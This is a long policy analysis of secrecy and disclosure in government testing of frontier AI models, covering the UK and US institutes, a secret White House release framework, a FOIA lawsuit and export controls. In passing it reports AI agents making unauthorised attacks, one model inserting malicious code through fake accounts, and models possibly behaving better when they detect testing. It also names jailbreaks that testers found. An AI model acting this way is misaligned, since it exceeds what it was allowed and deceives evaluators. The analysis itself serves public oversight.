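| Working attacks and laboratory details | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
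| Questions and answers | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |

The same limits apply to findings, and secrecy about the rules that govern a release needs a separate justification.

### Findings that could help attackers

Some true findings are information hazards, meaning that they are dangerous to publish. If AISI found a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, anyone who read the prompt could use it until the developer blocked it. Publishing the model's answer would be worse, because it would remain useful to an attacker after the prompt was blocked. Even advocates of openness have no good reason to want either in a public report.

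CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how testers can publish less detail about more dangerous subjects. For its test of hacking safeguards, CAISI gave the number of requests (30) and listed the kinds of activity they covered, such as sabotage and evading defences. It described the biology test only as a private set of sensitive questions. It also scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so a would-be attacker can't use the scores to find the model with the most accurate advice.

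Whether to keep a test's result secret is a harder question. If the public learns that one model is much better than the rest at breaking into company networks, criminals learn it too. But officials who want to hide an embarrassing result can almost always say it would be useful to an enemy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

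The governments' own practice suggests that most verdicts are safe to publish. CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.2 would help build cyberattacks without refusing, even though anyone can download that model and nobody can recall or repair the copies. If publishing that was acceptable, it's hard to see why the same kind of verdict on a closed model, which the developer can still fix or restrict, should stay secret permanently. Defenders also need this information. Budd argued that businesses had used, or at least could have used, CAISI's findings on DeepSeek to avoid unsafe products.

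GLM-5.2 was already public when CAISI wrote about it, whereas a company about to launch a closed model may need a few weeks to repair a flaw. This justifies delaying publication of the verdict until the repair or the release, and withholding the working attack for longer. It doesn't justify hiding that a test took place, how long it lasted or which version the testers had, since none of these facts would help anyone attack the model.

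Secrecy law may stop officials from publishing findings from classified tests, but that doesn't mean that publishing them would do any harm.

### Trade secrets

Testers may learn things that a competitor would pay for, such as how a developer's filters score a prompt. Deeper access could reveal what the developer trained the model on. A developer that feared leaks would share less, and the tests would get worse.

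Before a launch, even the existence of a test can be commercially sensitive, because rivals and investors can infer that a new model is nearly ready. That reason for secrecy no longer applies once the developer announces the model. The name of the version and the number of days the testers had it don't reveal how the company built the model.

A model's scores are also commercially sensitive, and companies might object to publishing them because a bad one could drive customers away. But a bad score is no more a trade secret than a car's poor crash rating, and developers already publish their good scores. CAISI has also published American models' hacking scores, measured with the safeguards off, for comparison with Chinese models. If those scores revealed nothing the companies needed to protect, a report on the American models could include them too.

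*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was more discreet. It reports that four closed models had completed the simulated attack on a company called "The Last Ones", the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, but does not name the four in the text. However, AISI had announced in May that a newer checkpoint of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so a reader could reasonably guess that Mythos was one of them.

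A detailed account of a safeguard's weakness could help attackers and show rivals how the filters work. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for private audits with public conclusions addresses both risks. The trade-secret argument is therefore a reason to withhold the technical evidence, but a weak reason to withhold the conclusion.

### Keeping developers willing to share

AISI and CAISI can't force a company to hand over a model. If a developer expects every test to bring bad publicity, it may offer only the finished product or nothing at all. The public would then lose the benefit of private fixes like those that testing led to in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025. On this argument, some secrecy is justified because it secures early access, which is more valuable than published reports.

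This is the most flexible of the four reasons, because it depends on what the company objects to, while the other three depend on what a fact would reveal. A developer could object to publishing the verdict, the version tested or the number of days of testing, and an institute that needed access to the developer's next model would have to take each objection seriously. The developer would then have considerable control over what the public learns about its product.

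AISI's experience suggests that companies tolerate more openness than the argument implies. It published its findings on Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by June the same company had also given it early access to Fable. In September, AISI disclosed Astra's unauthorised attacks, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing that model in the autumn. AISI lost early access for 17 days that autumn, but this followed a White House request to the companies.

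This evidence has limits. AISI has more money and staff than CAISI and finds flaws that developers want to know about, so companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. A weaker institute might not be able to report as candidly. AISI may also have left out findings or softened its wording to protect its access, and outsiders couldn't tell.

In June 2026, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the office's power. The company evidently wasn't afraid of an office that published some of its work. But CAISI hadn't published a full report on an OpenAI model since the joint test of o1 in 2024, so OpenAI had little recent experience of unwelcome publicity from it. Analysts thought the new classified process might worry developers more, because national security officials could decide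 that a model was risky and slow its release. If so, secrecy won't necessarily make companies more willing to take part.

The need for cooperation can justify giving a developer time to respond to a finding and perhaps keeping an early or disputed result private until both sides have checked it. But it's a poor reason to hide the existence of a test that the developer has already mentioned in its system card. If a company uses a government test as a credential, people can reasonably ask how long the test lasted and which version of the model it covered.

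### Tests that lose their value once known

Publishing test questions makes it easier for a model to memorise the answers, and a model that has memorised 600 chemistry answers may be no better at chemistry. The US road-safety agency can publish its crash data, as the Associated Press points out. This is less of a problem for car safety tests, because a manufacturer that strengthens a car to pass a known crash test has usually made it safer in that kind of crash.

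According to DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released roughly two months earlier. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro using some tests that weren't public and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

To combine the tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of success is

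*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and the chance rises as its ability exceeds the difficulty by more. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points multiply the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. Opus would therefore have about a 75% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. By DeepSeek's account of the two models, both would have had roughly an even chance.

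The individual tests suggest why the two accounts differed:

| Test | Public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 63% | 46% |

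DeepSeek came close to Opus on the first two public tests and fell well behind on the two whose questions weren't public. Memorised answers would produce this pattern. But DeepSeek also did badly on the public hacking test, and a test like GPQA can't show much of a gap when both models score near the top. DeepSeek may also have reported only the tests that suited its model. CAISI had at least chosen its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them according to the results.

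Outsiders can't check whether a secret test's questions are sensible or its marking is right, and a badly made test could mislead a government for years. CAISI reduced this risk by rerunning a public test and getting the same result as DeepSeek, which showed that it had set the model up properly. This check didn't assess the quality of the secret questions.

An institute can keep its questions private and still publish nearly everything else. Scale AI did so with its chemistry test, DualChem. One of its executives told FedScoop that the company kept the data private because models learn, in effect, to pass tests that are widely available. But it disclosed that the test had 600 questions, explained how experts had written and reviewed them, and published the results. Models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's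 *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. AISI had similarly described its 600 private questions in 2024 without publishing them.

Tests also need less secrecy as they age. When AISI published its Mythos results in April 2026, no other model had completed "The Last Ones". By late July, four closed models had completed it, and Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, had done so once in 10 attempts. Once most leading models can pass a test, it is of little further use for measuring the frontier. Its makers could then release the questions or the full simulation, and outside experts could check whether governments had been right to trust the earlier results.

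## Unpublished rules for release: the US framework of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, the White House completed a set of rules for reviewing frontier models before release. It went through them with leading AI companies but decided not to publish them. A government can publish its rules for testing models and still keep its findings about a model secret.

The rules determine which models officials review, for how long, and who else can use a model before the public does, whereas a test result concerns only one model. Knowing the rules would help even people who never see a result. If they knew that testers always had the final version of a model for 30 days, they could learn much more from a line in a system card about government testing. They could also notice if officials treated two companies differently.

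### Why secrecy is harder to justify for rules

Most of the reasons for keeping test results confidential apply only weakly to rules. Knowing that a review lasts 30 days doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The rules apply to several companies, so they shouldn't contain any one company's secrets. Participating companies have already read the rules, so publication is unlikely to deter them.

The risk of spoiling the test is more serious. If a developer knew the score at which its model became subject to review, it could try to keep the model just below it. But the government shares its thresholds with developers when it chooses to, so secrecy hides them more reliably from the public than from the companies best placed to game them. A threshold may still be worth hiding from foreign governments, which could learn from it what American intelligence considers a serious cyber threat. Officials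 could also reasonably hide where they store a model, since the location could help a thief.

These are good reasons to black out a number or a paragraph. Withholding the whole document needs a stronger reason.

### The executive order of June 2026

Officials halted CAISI's reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to complete two tasks.

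The first was to create the classified hacking assessment, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this choice significant because it gives an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted.

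The second was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer could also help the government choose those partners. The model would therefore go first to the government, then to the partners, and then to everyone else.

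Trump's order sets a maximum review period of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply. Thirty days is about 20 working days, roughly the period in the European code of practice. Mondaq reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days.

The order doesn't require any company to participate, and it states that nothing in this part of it authorizes a mandatory licence or government approval for new models. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the arrangements could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

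Companies soon had a reason to want the government's goodwill. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended access to them worldwide. The department had never before used those powers to control access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

### What is known about the framework

On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been complete by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but that the White House wouldn't disclose what the final version contained or who had seen it. The order had classified the hacking tests but not the framework, and the official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them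 to everyone".

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers had to guess at its terms. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who had been briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they described these terms:

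- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- The framework excludes open-weight models.
- During the review of up to 30 days, employees have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who uses it.
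- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This would reduce the risk of testing an outdated checkpoint, and publishing the rule wouldn't reveal anything about a particular model.

Excluding open models leaves a large gap. China's Kimi K3, for example, is outside the framework despite its hacking ability. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. A voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers, but the public can't tell whether officials had other reasons for excluding open models made in the United States.

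The review is also harder to scrutinize because no single agency is responsible for it. If a covered model later causes serious harm, Congress will need to know who examined it and who decided that the examination was adequate.

### Trusted partners

Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model before the public does. Under the order, this early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, could use a powerful hacking model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals had the same tool.

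A software company with a few weeks' head start could also benefit commercially by building products on the model while its competitors waited. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warned that partners might in turn have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

The White House hasn't named the partners or explained how it chooses them. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify. That matters for AISI, which depends on early access to American models. The British government didn't respond to Axios's questions.

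### GOLD EAGLE

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws. Frontier models can find such flaws much faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may waste time scanning the same program. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and help distribute the repairs.

The White House (2026) launched GOLD EAGLE on 14 July and said that it was already receiving reports. The Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and War worked on it with companies, but the announcement named none of them and gave no terms of participation. For a legal basis, the announcement referred only to the government's "existing authorities and resources".

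GOLD EAGLE handles flaws in ordinary software, many of which AI models may have found. It doesn't decide which models companies can release. Details of unrepaired flaws should clearly stay secret, but the terms on which a company joins the clearinghouse are much less sensitive.

GOLD EAGLE's legal position is also fragile. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but that protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official conceded at the launch that, if Congress didn't renew it, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August, the Senate voted to extend it, but only to 11 December. Congress had to decide whether to keep the law without having seen the terms of GOLD EAGLE, which depended on it.

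### The lawsuit

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework and GOLD EAGLE from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls. It used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to see US government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

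Protect Democracy sued all four in a federal court in Washington on 1 September (Civil Action 26-3064). Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangements a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Companies that don't become trusted partners can't find out why. The complaint also points out that independent testers don't know whether the government checks for failures like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

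The group asked for the framework's text, the participants and the legal authority, and said it wasn't seeking classified information such as the hacking tests or the threshold. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that speed was essential because each new model could go through the review before the public had seen the rules. It also said that California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government already required.

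Favouritism was one of the group's main concerns. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against those that limited how their technology could be used. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's decision to label one such company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

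The ruling gives reason to worry that officials might punish a company through the review, but it isn't evidence that they have. Anthropic commented on the draft framework and attended the August meeting, so the White House hadn't excluded it. No documented case shows that officials chose a trusted partner as a favour, but outsiders would struggle to find such a case because the names and the criteria are both secret.

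Protect Democracy also argues that no statute expressly authorizes the framework or GOLD EAGLE. This matters less if the framework is really voluntary, because officials arguably don't need a special law to look at a model that a company has chosen to show them. They would need one to stop a company from releasing a model, and Trump doesn't claim to give them that power in his order. The complaint describes the government as already deciding which models companies may release. Its best evidence is the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June, which came before the framework and rested on export-control powers. Without the framework's text, it is hard to judge whether the framework itself puts any pressure on companies.

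### The reply of 30 October

In mid-September, the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement.

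The government's reply came on 30 October, 84 days after the original request. It included a list describing each record and the reason for withholding it, which lawyers call a Vaughn index. The news site Bot Mutiny summarized the letter and the list, which Protect Democracy had posted online. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full:

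| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The list shows that officials were clearing trusted partners more than a month before they completed the framework and were still doing so in mid-September. The messages concern access to a "covered model", so the government was already applying the system to real products.

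The list doesn't include any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. There may be no written terms, or another agency may hold them. Homeland Security and the Department of War helped set up the clearinghouse, and Protect Democracy didn't sue either of them.

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. The letter claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This seems inconsistent with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may contain a classified detail, such as the threshold for covered models. Companies were shown the framework, but it could still have been classified then, since some of their staff may hold security clearances.

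Even if some details are classified, FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says it can't separate anything in the 60 pages. That is surprising, because at least some of the framework's terms reported in the press, such as the exclusion of open models, look harmless. But courts don't generally treat a press leak as an official disclosure, so the reports alone don't oblige the government to release those passages.

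Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires the government to keep secret. The government relies on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. That protection makes sense, because a company that finds an attacker in its network may not tell officials if the details could become public. It is less clear how the law protects a framework that the government wrote and showed to companies, though it could cover any passages that describe cyber threats or defences reported by companies.

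Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information that the government gets from outside. The government applies it to the messages about trusted partners, which it says are based on confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. This is one of its stronger arguments, because a developer's competitors would like to know who its customers are, and attackers might target a company that had early access to a powerful hacking model. But it only justifies hiding the names. The government could still disclose how many partners there are, which industries they come from, and how it chooses them.

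Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications, including advice and drafts that officials exchange before making a decision, communications with the president, and confidential advice from government lawyers. Officials may stop giving frank advice if they expect it to be published, and the public could mistake a rejected idea for policy.

These grounds fit the draft executive order well. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The government identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It can therefore keep the lawyers' discussion private, and doing so doesn't show that the programmes lack a legal basis. But it could tell the public which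 laws it relies on without revealing that discussion.

The same exemption is less convincing for the framework, which the White House described as complete. Courts generally don't let agencies use the protection for internal deliberation to hide a policy they have adopted and are applying. The government may have a better chance with the protection for presidential communications, which can extend to finished documents. It would still have to explain why a document it had reviewed with several companies was an internal communication.

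The White House's broader defence is that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Protect Democracy largely accepts this, since it didn't ask for the tests or the threshold. The two mainly disagree about the remaining rules, such as who reviews a model and how a company becomes a trusted partner.

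The administration has made some voluntary terms public. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The agreement commits them to their own safety controls and to outside audits. It is separate from the August framework, so it doesn't reveal how the government's own review works.

No ruling on the exemptions had been reported by early December 2026. A judge can read withheld records in private and order the government to release all or part of them. Reviewing a seven-page framework this way would be fairly quick, but FOIA is generally slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple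 request. Developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so several more could go through the review before a court decides whether the public may read the review's rules.

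## Who can withhold a model, and who can stop a release

The White House framework of August 2026 lets developers decide, at least formally, whether to show a model to the government and whether to release it afterwards. AISI works on similar terms. This arrangement casts doubt on two assumptions behind the claim that confidential testing can replace public scrutiny: that testers judge models independently, and that their findings change what developers release.

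### Testing by consent

A regulator has powers that don't depend on the goodwill of the companies it oversees. The US road-safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Carmakers have to meet those standards even if they dislike a test result.

AISI and CAISI can only ask developers to cooperate. The developer decides whether to take part, which version to hand over and when, and what to do about the results. A developer that has taken part for years can skip one model and then come back without explaining why. The European Commission and some US states have legal powers over developers, but the two institutes can't use them.

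### How the risk of losing access could soften a finding

An institute that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason not to upset the company over the current one. Suppose publishing a damaging result would do about as much good as testing one more model, and the institute expects to test ten more models from the same developer. If publishing has a 10% chance of ending its access, the institute can expect to lose one test (10 × 0.1), which cancels out the benefit. At any higher risk, even staff who wanted only to do the most good would keep quiet, without any threat from the developer.

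Testers can soften a finding without writing anything false. They might choose a question likely to have a reassuring answer, publish only after the launch, or average a bad result with other companies' results. To outsiders, much of this looks like ordinary caution. When AISI identified five models only by colour in 2024, it may have been protecting its access to models or keeping a promise of confidentiality.

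A developer that denies AISI access loses free expert help in finding flaws, and newspapers may report the refusal. The actual risk of losing access could therefore be well below 10%, especially for an institute as well funded as AISI.

There seems to be no documented case of either institute softening a finding to keep its access, and AISI was often blunt in 2026. In April, its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but AISI disclosed that it couldn't check whether the final version worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On 28 September, AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, although its access to future OpenAI models was in doubt.

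The AI Security Institute was equally frank about Anthropic. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the company disagreed over whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. The institute would probably have avoided this argument if it had been afraid of Anthropic.

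There is much less evidence about CAISI, because it has published no full report on an American model since 2024. Its candour about Chinese models doesn't add to that evidence, since CAISI could download those models without anyone's permission.

### Late and missing access before 2026

AISI's access to models has had gaps almost since the institute was founded. In February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing models before their release. Over the following months, the press reported that leading developers still hadn't given it the early access that politicians had expected after the Bletchley Park summit. These accounts could both be true, since AISI could have begun testing with only one cooperative developer.

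In 2025, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its public safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. They objected that Google had published its safety information late and hadn't made clear what part government testers had played. The dispute also showed how little Parliament could do, since its members could write to Google but had no law to make it give AISI the model.

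### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, at first only for approved American organisations. The UK AI Security Institute didn't get the model before the launch. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The company gave similar American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

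Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected the company had acted at Washington's request, but they had no confirmation. AISI had by then published its account of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, but nothing on record supports the idea that Anthropic was punishing the institute, and a better explanation soon appeared.

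On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK's AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

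One reasonable argument for the American position is that if a model can break into well-defended networks, the government of the country where it was built may want to repair its own systems before anyone else gets the model. But the request applied to an ally's testing institute, and British defenders would have less time to prepare for the same model.

The US government only asked, so the companies could have refused. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek retelling of Politico's report, describes a choice between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the Trump White House. The White House's displeasure was a serious threat to Anthropic, because the government had effectively taken its two best models off the market three months earlier. Testing by consent therefore needed the agreement of both the developer and its government.

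It is less clear how many models AISI did not get to test. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the release of Opus 5.5 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But neither company had answered his questions, so only the case of Mythos 5.1 is well established. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, but this doesn't contradict the senior official's account, because American agencies might have tested it first.

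AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing Anthropic model in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that the institute's relationships still let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". Choosing models this way is sensible, since AISI doesn't need to test every minor update. But Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields that AISI worries about most.

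### How access returned

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without angering the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal came 17 days after Politico's report, but AISI's access had been incomplete for almost six weeks, from when it missed Mythos 5.1.

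The institute regained its access through diplomacy. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The governments don't seem to have published any agreement that would prevent another interruption.

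AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon that month, but Politico hadn't named Google among the companies that received the request. GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that access had returned. OpenAI confirmed that AISI had tested a version of the model before its release, which took place in mid-November, according to TRT Haber. That was about five weeks after the reversal. It isn't public whether American agencies had tested Astra before AISI did, or whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. In December, AISI said it would also run its hardest cyber test on other companies' models, The Straits Times reported.

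### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, the US government showed it could take a model off the market without any law on AI. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was the public version, with filters that sent risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model.

On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

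Lutnick relied on export controls, which normally govern the sale of goods and technology to other countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Export regulations let the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will end up with military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia.

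Applying these rules to a chatbot was new. The department had to treat the model as something it could control and a person's use of it as an export, even though the model's files never left the company's servers. It did this through a letter to one company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts such case-by-case action with public rulemaking, which lets affected people comment before a rule takes effect.

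In the letter that Bloomberg saw, Lutnick cited no government test or other factual reason for the restrictions. The process began when an Amazon researcher found what looked like a jailbreak in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A senior official later blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders can't check that complaint about the company's conduct against a test result.

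Anthropic disputed the danger, saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company's statement in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the model found a few minor, known flaws in the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but one security researcher who saw the work also described it as defensive research. Another report, from a single source, linked the controls to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this.

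On 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again because he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but Fable remained under the controls. Four days later, the department lifted the restrictions on both models after a review of its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's technical staff had met officials during the dispute, but it isn't clear from the public record whether CAISI took part or why the department changed its mind.

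On 26 June, another developer, which had just seen what could happen to its competitor Anthropic, limited its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials their names. No licence requirement forced it to do this, and it called the move a "short-term step".

Export controls are also poorly suited to many of the risks that institutes test for, because they restrict access to a model by nationality. A company that could verify its users' nationalities could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans and still obey the order. Fable went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't verify theirs.

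### Why one jailbreak stopped a model and another didn't

Two months before the order against Anthropic, AISI had found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The two cases had very different outcomes:

| | GPT-5.5, April | Fable 5, June |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the weakness | AISI | A researcher at Amazon |
| Reported weakness | A universal jailbreak | A jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow |
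| Developer's response | Changed the safeguards | Disputed the danger |
| Outside check before wider use | AISI couldn't verify the final version | The Commerce Department held a review but published no findings |
| Outcome | OpenAI released the model | Anthropic switched off the model worldwide |

Transformer used the GPT-5.5 case to argue that developers shouldn't have the final say on dangerous models. OpenAI said its own outside testers had found the final safeguards effective, and it could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. The release may have been safe. But AISI, which had found the weakness, couldn't confirm the fix or delay the launch until it had done so.

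The comparison isn't exact, because AISI is British and couldn't have used American export controls, and Fable's underlying model may have been more dangerous than GPT-5.5. The Trump administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its technology, so it is hard to know how much the jailbreak mattered. Even so, GPT-5.5 went on sale despite the broader weakness AISI found, while the US government stopped Fable within days of its launch after Amazon reported what may have been a smaller one.

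Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, which supports that argument. A government that wants to stop dangerous releases therefore needs a rule for how serious a weakness must be to block one. The public still doesn't know what rule, if any, Lutnick applied.

### CAISI and the White House

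Testers also have to be independent of their own government, which may want a company to succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to safety. CAISI has little formal protection. As of May 2026, Congress hadn't passed any of the bills that would give it a permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Lutnick changed its name and emphasis in 2025 simply by announcing it.

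In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer and one of the developers CAISI tests. That could be a legitimate concern, but Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. Some officials thought his removal had more to do with the administration's feud with the company, Hindustan Times reported.

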